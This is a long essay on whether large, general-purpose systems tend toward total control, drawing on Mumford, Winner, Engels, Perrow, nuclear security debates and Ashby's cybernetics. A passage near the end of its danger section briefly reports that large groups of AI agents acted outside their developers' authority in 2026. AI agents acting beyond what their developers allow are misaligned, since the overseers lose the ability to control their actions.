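# Whether Large, General-Purpose Systems Tend Toward Total Control Regardless of Intent

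## What exactly is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

A national identity register gives every resident one number and one record, which tax offices, clinics, banks and the police all use. Its founders may only want to pay each pension to the right person. But a resident whose record contains a mistake can lose a bank account, a prescription and a benefit in the same week, and the clerk they ask for help may have no power to correct it.

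Critics of technology have drawn a general claim from cases like this: systems that grow large and serve many purposes end up controlling the people inside them, whatever their makers wanted. The worry goes back at least to nineteenth-century critics of industry such as Peter Kropotkin and William Morris. People now raise it about artificial intelligence, since a single model can answer questions, write letters and screen job applications for millions of users. Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on the version, and its defenders have not always said which one they mean.

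### Where the claim comes from

The version of the claim that reaches furthest back in history comes from Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and technology. In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Mumford (1964) argued that two kinds of technology have existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics is small-scale production that relies on human skill and is directed by the craftsman or farmer. Authoritarian technics, which he dated to the rise of kingship around the fourth millennium BC, organizes masses of people from a centre into work gangs, armies and bureaucracies. He thought automation had revived the authoritarian kind and removed its worst weakness, its dependence on people, who could disobey. He argued that people accept this system because everyone gets a share of the goods as long as they take what it offers, in the quantities it requires.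 He called his argument a warning, not a prediction.

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, used the word "technique" for the whole body of efficient methods, organizational as well as mechanical, and held that it expands of its own accord. The social critic Ivan Illich argued in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) that an enterprise that grows past its natural scale first defeats its own purpose and then becomes a threat to society. By "tools" he meant institutions as well as machines.

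Illich described two thresholds, or "watersheds". At the first, new knowledge solves a plain problem and anyone can measure the gain. He put medicine's at about 1913, when a patient with a recognized disease began to have a better than even chance of getting an effective treatment from a trained doctor. At the second, the institution has started to create the kind of trouble it exists to remove. He placed medicine's in the mid-1950s, and thought motor transport had passed its own once society as a whole spent more time on traffic than vehicles saved. Researchers could, in principle, check the transport claim by counting the hours. The medical claim is harder to test because, as Illich conceded, society has no quantitative standard for adding up loneliness, social control or prolonged suffering. If a threshold can't be located, the claim that it exists can't be disproved.

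The American political theorist Langdon Winner asked whether a technology's own properties can favour a form of authority. His *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) did more than the others to break that question into parts that evidence could bear on.

### The terms

Scale is how many people, places or transactions one system handles under common rules. Generality is how many different purposes and situations its builders intend it to serve without being rebuilt. A system can easily have one without the other. A card payment network has enormous scale but does one thing, while a paper notebook is very general but lacks scale, because no common rule governs what people write in theirs. The claim is about systems that have both.

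A 2025 essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes what scale changes even when the rules are just as bad as before. Employers used to turn away qualified women and minority applicants one at a time, with a person making each decision. Automated screening lets employers turn them all away at once.

An abstraction represents a situation by keeping some of its features and discarding the rest. An identity register, for example, records a woman's name, date of birth and address, but not that she looks after her neighbour's children. The political scientist James C. Scott used "legibility" for the related work of making people and places countable so that officials can administer them from a distance.

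Totalizing control is control that reaches most areas of life, leaves few workable alternatives and is hard for those under it to contest or reverse. All three conditions matter. A national postcode system covers everybody and offers no way out, but it isn't totalizing because it affects so little of life. A prison meets all three conditions with a few hundred inmates, so total control does not require scale. The claim is that scale tends to lead to control. Total control does not require poverty either. Illich observed that prisoners in rich countries often have more goods and services than their families outside, but no say over any of them.

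Centralization is the movement of decisions, or of the means of deciding, into fewer hands. It is a much weaker condition than total control, and much of what critics offer as evidence of total control is evidence only of centralization.

Intent is what the builders or operators want a system to do, which can differ greatly from what it does. The mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s, is an example. The machines cost more than $50,000 each and suited only very large farms. Winner reports that the number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and that by the late 1970s mechanization had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. It became concentrated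 anyway because decades of agricultural research had favored the interests of large producers. This is a good case of centralization without intent, but not of totalizing control, since the machine gave the remaining growers no control over most of anyone's life.

### Two meanings of control

"Control" can mean that people at the top of a system use it to govern others. Winner's example is Cyrus McCormick II, who spent an estimated $500,000 in the mid-1880s on pneumatic moulding machines for his Chicago reaper plant. The machines made worse castings at higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, by which time they had broken the skilled moulders' union. McCormick's intent can explain this case without a theory of autonomous technology.

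"Control" can also mean that a system constrains everyone in it, including its managers, while nobody directs it. Mumford meant this when he wrote that the centre of authority now lies "in the system itself". He thought that even the technical elite had become trapped in the organization they had invented. Illich similarly thought that managers can create new demands and even limit output but cannot reverse the basic structure they manage.

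"Total control" can mean that a ruler or owner controls people through a system, or that the system constrains people with no one in command. A critic can switch between these meanings without noticing, but each meaning needs different evidence. For the first, one can look for the person who gives the orders and see what happens when someone with other aims takes over. If people then regain their freedom, the system was an instrument. The second is much easier to assert than to demonstrate, because a free system may also have no one in command. Better evidence would be that operators sincerely tried to loosen the constraints and failed, or that the constraints remained after a change of leadership.

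### Required or compatible, inside or outside

Winner found two claims inside the statement that some technologies are inherently political. The requirement claim is that a technology cannot work without a certain form of authority, a practical necessity like a car's need for wheels. Friedrich Engels believed this of factories, and Winner's own clearest case is the atom bomb, which he thought requires a rigid chain of command. The compatibility claim is that a technology fits one form of authority much better than others, though people could run it differently. Many advocates in the 1970s argued that solar power suits democracy better than a huge power station does, because builders can sensibly spread solar equipment over many sites and local people can understand and manage it.

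His other distinction is between social conditions internal to the working of a system, such as a captain's authority over a crew, and external conditions in the wider society. Engels made an internal claim about the factory and treated its meaning for society at large as a separate matter, whereas the solar advocates made an external claim. The environmentalist Denis Hayes came close to combining the more demanding half of each distinction when he wrote that safe reliance on nuclear power as the main source of energy may be possible only in a totalitarian state.

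Totalizing control is by definition an effect outside the system, since it reaches most areas of life. Proving that every ship needs a captain would therefore establish nothing about how the port should govern itself. Anyone who argues from a system's internal needs has to explain how authority spreads beyond it, and Winner suggested two ways. The first is through habits of mind. He cited a study of American business leaders who, used to hierarchy in the firm, had grown impatient with "one man, one vote" in politics. He called such findings far from conclusive, which seems right. The second is through danger. If power companies adopted plutonium as a common fuel, the fear of theft would give governments a reason to use background checks, wiretaps and informers on ordinary citizens, as the legal writer Russell Ayres had warned in 1975. This argument is better because it includes a mechanism,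 but it was a forecast.

Winner's own discussion raises two complications. What a technology requires can depend on context. A ship at sea may need a single captain and an obedient crew, while the same ship in dock needs only a caretaker. Whether something is "required" is also never a purely empirical question. If a factory run by a workers' council produces fewer goods, whether it has failed to work depends on how much output one would give up for a say in running it. Winner complained that people in technological societies tend to treat that trade as settled.

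### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that scale always produces total control. A single large, general system would refute it if its users kept workable alternatives and a real means of contesting decisions. One candidate comes from Mumford, who noted that the Roman Empire, once it had broken resistance and collected its taxes, left its subjects a large degree of local autonomy in religion and government. He attributed this to the resistance of farming villages, which he counted among the weaknesses that the authoritarian system overcame only in modern times. A defender can therefore restrict the claim to modern systems, but then the counterexample must also be modern. The electricity grid is one possibility, since it serves almost everybody for almost any purpose and the company that runs it has little say in what people do with the current. One could reply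 that dependence on the grid already amounts to total control, but that would make the claim true by definition, and no observation could refute it.

A more cautious version of the claim is that scale creates pressure toward total control, which people must resist. Illich's book fits this version better than its gloomier pages suggest. He took China's "barefoot doctors", lay health workers who trained in short courses and kept their ordinary jobs, as proof that people can suddenly reverse the direction of a major institution, though he doubted the change would last. Evidence for this version would be that control tends to increase as systems grow when nobody resists, and increases less when somebody does. If control decreased as often as it increased in systems nobody resisted, that would refute it. Scale might even reduce control. Daniel Boorstin, the American historian, credited television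 with the power to create a new democratic world, and Winner remarked that hardly an invention appears without someone proclaiming it the salvation of a free society.

This version is also the easiest to make unfalsifiable. If every case in which total control doesn't develop counts as successful resistance, nothing can refute the claim. To test it, an observer has to identify the resistance (such as a court, a rival supplier or a right to leave) before looking at the outcome.

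It is also hard to tell whether large systems cause control. The O'Reilly essay describes how the American retailer Target inferred from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant and sent advertising to her home that revealed it to her parents. The essay argues that companies had the computers and statistics to do this in the 1980s, but lacked the data until national chains replaced the thousands of independent shops that had made the sales. On this account, economics created the scale. A correlation between big data systems and control might then show only that concentrated owners tend to have both, or that governments that already want control build big registers. The most useful comparisons would follow the same kind of system under different owners and governments, or one system before and after it grew.

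The weakest version is that scale makes control possible but intent determines whether it happens. Winner (1986), in *The Whale and the Reactor*, describes this as the conventional view of tools, on which a knife can slice bread or stab a passer-by and is itself morally neutral. If the same is true of large systems, outcomes should follow the aims of whoever runs them. Finding that operators with opposed aims ended up exercising much the same control would be strong evidence against it. The tomato harvester already counts against the strictest form of this view, as do the buses, buildings and pavements that shut disabled people out of public life through neglect rather than malice. A defender can still say that someone could have designed these things differently, as people later did with the buildings. Winner's deeper objection was that tools also change the activities they are used for,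 as when an industrial robot changes what counts as work in a factory. That is true, but changing what people do falls far short of controlling them.

### The objection that society shapes technology

Many sociologists and historians would object to all three versions, because each starts from a system and its effects on people. *The social shaping of technology*, a collection, rejects the assumption that technological change follows its own logic, which the public may welcome or protest against but cannot fundamentally alter. It argues, with examples from factories, homes and the military, that social context affects a technology at a fundamental level as it develops. Someone who takes this view would expect to find that the identity register was built by a state that wanted a population it could easily supervise, and would say that a different state would have built a different register,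 or none.

Some of the best support for this objection comes from Winner's own examples. The historian David Noble compared two kinds of automated machine tool, record/playback and numerical control. Their electronic and mechanical components were similar, but the choice between them had crucial consequences for the balance of power between managers and workers on the shop floor. The basic components alone therefore did not determine that balance.

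Winner granted much of this. He called the social view a needed corrective to naive technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by an internal dynamic alone and then moulds society to fit. But he argued that, taken literally, the corrective implies that technical things do not matter at all. Once a scholar had found the powerful people behind a machine, there would be nothing left to explain, and a reactor would raise no questions that a tax law would not. He wanted scholars to complement the social account by studying the properties of the technology itself. His best evidence is the atom bomb, which he thought no regime could manage loosely, whatever its politics.

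In *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty* (1993), Winner again complained that scholars of this school explain why one device wins out over its rivals but show almost no interest in what that device then does to communities and everyday life. Brey notes in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* that some philosophers have also criticized the social approach, while others, such as Andrew Feenberg, have tried to build its ideas into their own work.

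Part of this disagreement may come from studying technologies at different ages. Winner thought that people have by far the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and that they lose it as their choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. The end state is usually called lock-in, meaning that another design was once possible but changing the system is now too expensive or disruptive. A historian who studies the design stage will therefore tend to find choice, while one who studies a city decades after it built its highways will tend to find constraint, and both can be right. Better evidence for testing the pressure version should come from systems old enough for those choices to have become fixed. General-purpose AI models are still young, so finding that their developers can change them easily today would be weak evidence of how easily anyone could change them after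 hospitals, courts and schools had reorganized their work around them.

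## Does running a large or dangerous system require central authority?

People who think a large system needs someone in command usually give one of two reasons. The first is coordination, because when thousands of people do work that has to fit together, somebody must decide how. The second is danger, because when a single theft or mistake could kill everyone in a city, somebody must be in a position to prevent it. A post office is hard to coordinate but not very dangerous, and a freezer full of smallpox is very dangerous but easy to coordinate, so one reason could be sound even if the other is not.

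### Coordination in the mill and on the railroad

Friedrich Engels argued in *On Authority* (1872) that large-scale industry imposes authority under any social system because the work has to be coordinated. The short polemic was aimed at socialists who condemned every kind of authority, which Engels defined as the imposition of another's will on ours, presupposing our subordination. He imagined a cotton mill whose workers had overthrown the capitalists and owned it themselves. The cotton would still have to pass through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and everybody would have to start and stop together because the steam engine sets the hours. Questions about materials and methods would come up in every room all day. A delegate or, if possible, a majority vote would have to settle them, and whoever disagreed would have to give in. Engels saw the same need on railways, with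 the added risk of collisions, and on a ship in danger, where everybody's life depends on instant obedience to one person. He concluded that the scope of this authority tends to grow with the industry.

Engels's argument is sound, but it proves less than its tone suggests, because he defines authority so broadly that it would include a majority vote among friends choosing a restaurant. He showed that people who do interdependent work need decisions that bind all of them, but not that those decisions have to come from a centre or from the same people every time. His opponents had told him that workers would give their delegates a commission, not authority, and he mocked them for thinking that changing the name changed the thing itself. But if workers can replace a foreman next month, his position differs in more than name from that of a foreman they can't replace.

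Engels's case also rested partly on the steam engine. In the mills of his day, one engine drove all the machines through shafts and belts, so a spinner could hardly work alone at midnight. Electric motors on individual machines, which spread through factories in the early twentieth century, removed that constraint. Fixed shifts survived anyway, since people still had to hand work to one another and owners wanted expensive equipment in constant use. Some of the despotism Engels attributed to machinery was probably due to economics.

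The American business historian Alfred Chandler had better evidence, which concerned scale specifically. In *The Visible Hand* (1977) he argued that the railroads were the first American businesses to need a hierarchy of salaried managers. In October 1841 two passenger trains on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts collided head-on, killing two people and injuring seventeen. The company responded by making each manager responsible for a specific stretch of line and for reporting to headquarters. In the 1850s Daniel McCallum, who ran the much longer Erie Railroad, explained why long lines cost more per mile than short ones. The superintendent of a fifty-mile road could attend to everything in person, but nobody could do that over five hundred miles. Without a system of reports and ranks, waste grew with distance.

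The hierarchy stopped at the edge of each company, though. By the 1880s freight crossed the United States on the tracks of many railroads that had no common superior. The companies agreed on a common gauge and on ways of accounting for one another's wagons, and in November 1883 they put standard time zones into effect without waiting for Congress. So the railroads are evidence both for and against the claim that interdependent work needs command. Trains sharing a single track needed it because there was no time to negotiate, but two companies could work out who paid for a wagon while it waited in a yard.

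The American sociologist James Beniger turned this history into a general theory in *The Control Revolution* (1986). He argued that steam power made transport and production too fast for people to process the information needed to manage them, and he called the result a "crisis of control". It appeared first on the railroads, then among the merchants who distributed the goods, then in the factories, and finally in consumer markets. For example, continuous milling machinery produced more oatmeal than Americans were used to eating, so the miller had to advertise to sell it. Each crisis led to more bureaucracy and more information technology, from the telegraph to the computer.

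Beniger explains well why a large economy needs so much machinery for coordination, but it's less clear that he explains domination. He defined control as purposive influence toward a predetermined goal, however weak, so a thermostat and a porridge advertisement both count. Control of this kind could increase greatly while the people subject to it kept every alternative they had before.

The way scholars have chosen their cases is also a problem. Joerges (1999), in *High variability discourse in the history and sociology of large technical systems*, reviewed work by historians and sociologists on railways, telephones and power grids. He found that they often equated a system with the monopoly that ran it, so that the telephone system was Bell and electricity in France was the state utility EDF. They used "system" in a way that implied hierarchy and centralization, although nobody had made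 either part of the definition. Renate Mayntz, one of the founders of the field, conceded that she and her colleagues may have concentrated too much on hierarchical control, and she wanted them to study self-regulation too. If researchers identify large systems by looking for a central authority, they will miss any that lack one.

### What happened when workers ran the plant

Karl Marx, Engels's closest collaborator, had a somewhat different view. In *Capital* (1867) he argued that modern machinery removes the technical reason for binding a worker to one small operation for life, and that capitalism keeps this division of labour, in a worse form, for reasons that are not technical. He still thought joint work needs direction, as an orchestra needs a conductor. In the third volume he divided the manager's job into coordination, which all joint work needs, and policing, which exists because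 owners and workers have opposed interests. He argued that cooperative factories no longer had this reason for policing, because the workers paid the manager.

If Marx was right, a plant owned by its workers should keep its coordinators but need fewer supervisors. The plywood cooperatives of the American Pacific Northwest are a good test, because they competed with conventional mills that used much the same machinery to make the same product. The political scientist Edward Greenberg reported in *Workplace Democracy* (1986) that the cooperatives had far fewer supervisors. The economists John Pencavel and Ben Craig later found them at least as productive as the conventional mills. The cooperatives still had managers, hired by an elected board.

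In the 1950s Eric Trist and his colleagues at the Tavistock Institute in London compared two ways of organizing British coal mining, using similar equipment on similar coal. In one, each shift did a single narrow task and management had to coordinate the shifts. In the other, a group of about forty men took responsibility for the whole cycle, shared the pay and allocated the jobs themselves. The self-organizing group produced more and missed fewer shifts. Trist called this "organizational choice", and it is a clear counterexample to the idea that machinery determines who gives the orders.

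The evidence from car assembly is more ambiguous. At Volvo's Uddevalla plant in Sweden, which ran from 1989 to 1993, small teams built whole cars at fixed stations rather than on a moving line. Paul Adler and Robert Cole compared it with NUMMI, a joint venture of Toyota and General Motors in California where workers repeated short standardized tasks, and judged NUMMI much more productive. Christian Berggren, a Swedish researcher, replied that Uddevalla had been improving fast and had caught up with Volvo's conventional plant at Gothenburg, and that Volvo closed it because sales had collapsed. Both accounts may be right. Team assembly worked at a tolerable cost, but Volvo was not willing to pay for the experiment in a bad year. This supports the compatibility claim, with competition determining which way of organizing work survives.

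Binding decisions remain in all of these cases, but the cases show that such decisions can come from below, from a changing set of people, without stopping production. They are also small. A plywood mill has at most a few hundred workers, while Mondragon, the Basque group of cooperatives that employs tens of thousands, has professional managers and assembly lines much like its competitors'.

### Systems that need two kinds of authority

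Sorting workplaces by size may be a mistake. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, sorted them by coupling and complexity instead. His *Accidents, Normal* calls a system tightly coupled when it has no slack, meaning that the steps come in a fixed order and cannot wait, and there is only one way to do the job. It calls a system complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned, as in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since somebody can usually find another teacher or reverse a bad decision.

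Three Mile Island was both tightly coupled and complex. Four things failed, three of which had failed before, and the operators could have handled any one of the failures alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the core melted. Perrow thinks the whole core could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not noticed what the others had missed.

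Perrow's work bears directly on Engels's argument about authority. Perrow argued that a tightly coupled system needs central decisions, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. If the system is also complex, it needs local decisions too, because only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of small failures that interact. He thought it difficult and perhaps impossible to have both at once. Designers and managers like centralization, so in practice risky systems leaned that way and lost the benefits of local judgment. On this account, a nuclear plant may need central command and also be unsafe because of it.

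A rival school thinks some organizations have solved the problem. Its members study "high-reliability organizations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and recommend giving authority to whoever is nearest the danger. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists this kind of decentralization alongside clear priorities from the leadership and constant training. The usual example of decentralization is the flight deck, where the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

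*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) disputes this argument. It notes that the sailor can call off a landing but not order one, so the navy has delegated only a veto. The paper also argues that these organizations are not tightly coupled. Air traffic control, for example, is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. When the parts of a system do depend closely on one another, uncoordinated local decisions can cause accidents. Before the ferry disaster at Zeebrugge in Belgium, the people who decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable did not know how their choices affected one another's.

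They argue that Perrow gave up too early, because simpler and looser designs can usually reach the same basic goals, though less efficiently. In Perrow's own example, Canada's reactors are reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient, while the American industry scaled up a small naval design to an unsafe size to make power cheaper. The control room therefore needed a strict hierarchy partly because of an earlier decision about the price of electricity. Anyone who claims that nuclear power requires a certain kind of authority should be able to say which reactor they mean.

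### Danger: the bomb

Some systems cannot have a loose design. Winner's claim that the atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command seems almost obvious if one grants that nobody should explode a nuclear weapon without permission. How governments have handled the bomb makes the claim more interesting.

Governments want a nuclear weapon to go off whenever they order it and never otherwise. Strict centralization helps prevent unauthorized use, but it also lets an enemy disarm the country by killing the person with the authority to fire. States have therefore given more people the means to fire nuclear weapons than the authority to do so. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. Until 1998, Britain protected its air-dropped bombs with little more than a small cylindrical key. Its missile submarines can launch without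 a code from London, because their crews might have to act after London has been destroyed, so the rule that only the prime minister may decide depends on the discipline of naval officers.

Even strict rules may not describe what people do. Scott Sagan studied accidents and near misses in American nuclear forces and found, according to Perrow's summary, that the interests of the various services and units had made training ineffective and had often kept people from learning from accidents. I think Winner's claim still holds as a description of what every nuclear state tries to achieve, and nuclear weapons are the strongest example anyone has found of a system that requires central authority. But the claim is about controlling a few thousand guarded weapons, which is very different from controlling a society.

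### Danger: plutonium and the police

The prediction that the danger would reach society came from the debate about civilian nuclear power. *Policing Plutonium* (Ayres, 1975) made a legal argument with carefully stated conditions. It started from a proposal to recycle plutonium by separating it from spent reactor fuel and using it again. Spent fuel is hard to steal because a thief would need massive lead containers to move it. But separated plutonium is light enough for one person to carry, and the other ingredients of a crude bomb were sold commercially.

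Ayres then described what a government would have to do to prevent the theft of plutonium. Keeping accounts of it would not be enough, because the rules allowed for errors of 0.5 percent, and a patient employee could steal within that margin until he had enough for a bomb. So the government would also vet workers. In 1974 Congress had already allowed investigations of the "character, associations, and loyalty" of people with access to plutonium. At the Kerr-McGee plant in Oklahoma, workers had to take lie detector tests that included questions about union membership, talking to reporters and affairs with colleagues. To catch thieves outside the industry, the government would use informers and wiretaps, and a report to the Atomic Energy Commission had recommended infiltrating suspect groups. Ayres did not expect judges to resist, since they had turned down only 5 of the 1,676 applications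 for wiretap warrants made in 1971 and 1972. If someone did steal plutonium, the police could not detect it from a distance, so they would have to search house by house, and he thought martial law might follow.

Ayres argued that a society should weigh these costs before it built the industry, because afterwards the case for each measure would look overwhelming. The fear was respectable at the time. *Nuclear Power and Civil Liberties* quotes a British Royal Commission that called the effect on civil liberties a "central issue" in the debate over nuclear power. Denis Hayes's remark about a totalitarian state went further.

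The condition never came about in the United States. President Ford held back commercial recycling in 1976 and President Carter deferred it indefinitely in 1977, mainly because they feared that other countries would use the same technology to make weapons. Companies did not take up recycling even after Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981. The industry also turned out much smaller than planned. *The Non-State Adversary*, a chapter in a 1977 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, cites earlier projections of 2,000 reactors and over a million plutonium workers by 2020. By 1977 the forecast was 507 reactors in 2000, and at most 20,000 fuel-cycle jobs that needed a clearance. The actual number of reactors in 2000 was 104.

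People who work with nuclear material did come under tighter control. Diamond (1981), an energy reporter writing in a New York law review, described security clearances, surveillance systems and authority to use deadly force. *The Setting*, in the same issue, contains the stronger charge that surveillance and infiltration were in use against nuclear "terrorists", broadly defined. Today, Americans who want unescorted access to a reactor go through a background check and a psychological assessment, and then face random drug tests.

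France is a better test because it did what Ayres warned against. It gets around two thirds of its electricity from reactors, separates plutonium at La Hague in Normandy and has burned it in ordinary power stations since 1987. It has special gendarmerie units at the plants, keeps much about nuclear transport secret, and passed a law against intruding on nuclear sites in 2015, after regular intrusions by Greenpeace activists. In 1977 a police grenade killed a demonstrator, Vital Michalon, at the site of a fast reactor at Malville. EDF's security staff hired a firm that hacked a Greenpeace campaigner's computer. A court convicted EDF in 2011, and an appeal court cleared it in 2013 but upheld the conviction of one of its employees.

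That harm is real, and most of it fell on the industry's workers and opponents, but it isn't a police state. French police did search thousands of homes without a judge's warrant under a state of emergency, much as Ayres had imagined, but this was after the November 2015 Paris attacks, in which the attackers used rifles and homemade explosives. Fear of mass killing does loosen the limits on the police, as he described, but plutonium wasn't necessary for that to happen. Australia, which has no nuclear power stations, also passed a long series of surveillance and counterterrorism laws after 2001.

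In West Germany the prediction seemed at first to be coming true. The domestic intelligence service secretly bugged the home of Klaus Traube, a nuclear industry manager, because it suspected him of contact with terrorists. *Der Spiegel* exposed the operation in 1977, causing a national scandal. Protests against the Brokdorf reactor then led to a 1985 Constitutional Court ruling that strengthened the right to demonstrate. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Sweden and Finland both get a large part of their electricity from nuclear power and rank near the top of Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties every year.

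Hayes's version of the prediction is therefore wrong. Ayres's version is harder to judge. He was right about the workers and, so far, wrong about the general public. But the worst of his forecast was about what a government would do after a theft, and nobody is known to have stolen a bomb's worth of plutonium from a civilian plant. So the evidence from France covers the everyday running of a plutonium industry but not an emergency in one.

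The 1977 report to Congress also showed that the amount of policing depended on engineering. If companies separated plutonium and made fuel on one site, or mixed the plutonium with uranium before it left, no one would have to ship pure plutonium and there would be less reason to keep files on the public. Another option in the report was to accept a slightly higher risk of theft and forgo some kinds of surveillance. Legislators can decide how much of the demand for security to meet, whereas Ayres had treated that demand as one that would override every limit. They might not restrain it in the week after a theft, however.

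### A technology that anyone could use

Plutonium is scarce and comes from a few large plants, so a state can guard the plants and leave most people alone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen without that advantage. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which anyone could release nuclear energy with glass, a piece of metal and a battery. If millions of people could destroy a city, a few would do it.

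Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have limited means of preventing crime, the world has limited means of solving global coordination problems, and people have diverse motives, including a few who would destroy a great deal if they could. Bostrom thought the reliable remedy for easily made nuclear weapons would be more intensive preventive policing than any state has yet managed. He sketched a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts an officer to suspicious behaviour. He did not recommend building it now, and he recognized that such a system could entrench a tyranny.

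This is the danger argument in its purest form, and its conclusion follows if one grants a black ball with no defence against it. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argued that a civilization could collapse from its own complexity and interdependence without anyone drawing a black ball. If he is right, a single worldwide monitoring system might add to the fragility. The economist Bryan Caplan had made the most important point about the remedy in 2008, in a book that Bostrom co-edited. He argued that totalitarian states have tended to lose their grip partly because their people and leaders could see freer and richer countries outside. A world government would leave no such countries to see, so a totalitarian turn might never end. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has become a critic of Bostrom's school, objected more to its members than to the argument. In a 2021 essay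 in *Aeon*, Torres cited the surveillance proposal as a sign of how much they are prepared to justify.

The need for central authority seems to depend mainly on whether a dangerous technology requires a scarce ingredient. If it does, as with plutonium, a government can control the ingredient. If it doesn't, the options are to control people or to make the danger less deadly. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues defended a version of the second option called differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to harmful ones. Vaccines and software patches can provide some of the protection that Bostrom assigns to the police. They don't help against easy nukes, but Bostrom designed that example so that no defense would work. It is unclear how many real technologies resemble it.

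Artificial intelligence falls somewhere in between, and the companies that build it have started to treat its most dangerous abilities like a scarce ingredient. In September 2026 Axios reported, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that OpenAI would give the full hacking abilities of its new model to only a small group of testers. The company can do this because the model runs on computers it controls. The arrangement lasts only as long as nobody steals the model and no rival publishes one of similar ability for anyone to download. It also means that a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software may not get the best tool for finding its flaws, and that someone the company turns away has no court to appeal to. Still, this is central authority over one ability, and people can live their lives without noticing it. Bostrom's panopticon would become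 relevant if the limits on access failed and defenders could not keep up. Controlling access to a system also does not guarantee control of the system itself. In 2026 large groups of AI agents acted outside their developers' authority, which suggests that scale can also weaken central control.

### From the plant to the polity

Some systems may need strict internal authority, but even Engels did not expect it to spread to the rest of society. He expected political authority to disappear after the revolution and public functions to become simple administration, even as industry continued to extend its own discipline. The theory that irrigation works produced despotic states implies the opposite, that such authority can spread.

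One way authority might spread from the workplace into politics is through habit, as Winner suggested. The British political theorist Carole Pateman argued in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970) that people learn to take part in politics by taking part in decisions at work, which implies that a lifetime of following orders teaches them not to. The evidence is mixed. John Budd, Ryan Lamare and Andrew Timming (2018) used survey data from 27 European countries and found that employees with more say at work were more active in politics, but people who speak up at work may just be more inclined to speak up elsewhere. A 2008 study by Per Adman addressed this problem by following the same Swedes over time, and found no sign that gaining influence at work made them more active. Greenberg's plywood workers, who owned their mills, tended to develop the outlook of small proprietors. Habit therefore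 seems to carry little authority, if any, from the workplace into politics.

A more convincing argument starts from the danger itself. The American historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that nuclear weapons changed the American presidency by giving one person the right to start a nuclear war without asking Congress, and that the secrecy and emergency powers surrounding the weapon became a model for other government business. It's difficult to separate the effect of the bomb from the effects of the Cold War and a large standing army, which arrived at the same time. But Wills does identify an institution outside the weapons programme that changed in the predicted direction, and the nuclear power debate lacked such an example. Still, the change was in who decides about war, and Americans continued to vote presidents out of office.

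However, the countries that built the great hierarchical railroads and factories mostly extended the vote while they were doing it. The sociologists Dietrich Rueschemeyer, Evelyne Huber Stephens and John Stephens argued in *Capitalist Development and Democracy* (1992) that industry contributed to this by bringing workers together in places where they could organize. Timothy Mitchell, in *Carbon Democracy* (2011), linked it to coal, which travelled from the pit to the power station along a few railway lines. A fairly small number of miners, railwaymen and dockers could stop an economy by refusing to move it, and they used that power to win the vote, unions and social insurance. Oil needs fewer workers and moves by pipeline and tanker, so workers had much less power to disrupt its supply.

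The tight coupling that makes managers want obedience also makes them vulnerable to disobedience. How much this protects against total control depends on whether the system still needs many people to run it, and Mumford thought automation was ending that need.

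## Why does acting at scale require simplification, and when does that become domination?

Automation can reduce the number of people a ruler or a company depends on, but somebody still has to find out what is happening and decide how to respond. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), included an exercise on this problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

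A general faces an enemy army of ten divisions, and it takes a million bits a day to describe what each division is doing, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten signallers send him intelligence, each transmitting 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits per letter. That gives him 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 percent of the 10 million needed to describe the enemy's movements. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day, so even if he knew everything, his orders could not contain a separate reply to everything. He has to work from summaries and leave most of the detail to his officers.

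### Ashby's law

Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs as many distinct responses as there are distinct disturbances to correct. He proved it with a table in which each row is a possible disturbance, each column is a response the controller can make, and each cell is the resulting outcome. The controller sees which row has come up and then picks a column.

Suppose an agriculture ministry has 64 kinds of field and 8 packages of seed and fertilizer, and wants every field to produce the same yield. Suppose also that no package gives the same yield in two kinds of field. Each package can then produce a particular yield, say two tonnes a hectare, in at most one kind of field, so the 8 packages together can bring at most 8 kinds to that yield. The same limit applies to any other yield, so the 64 kinds of field will have at least 8 different yields.

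The same calculation is easier in bits. Sixty-four conditions are 6 bits, because 2⁶ is 64, and 8 responses are 3 bits. The variety left in the outcomes is at least 6 − 3 = 3 bits, or 8 outcomes.

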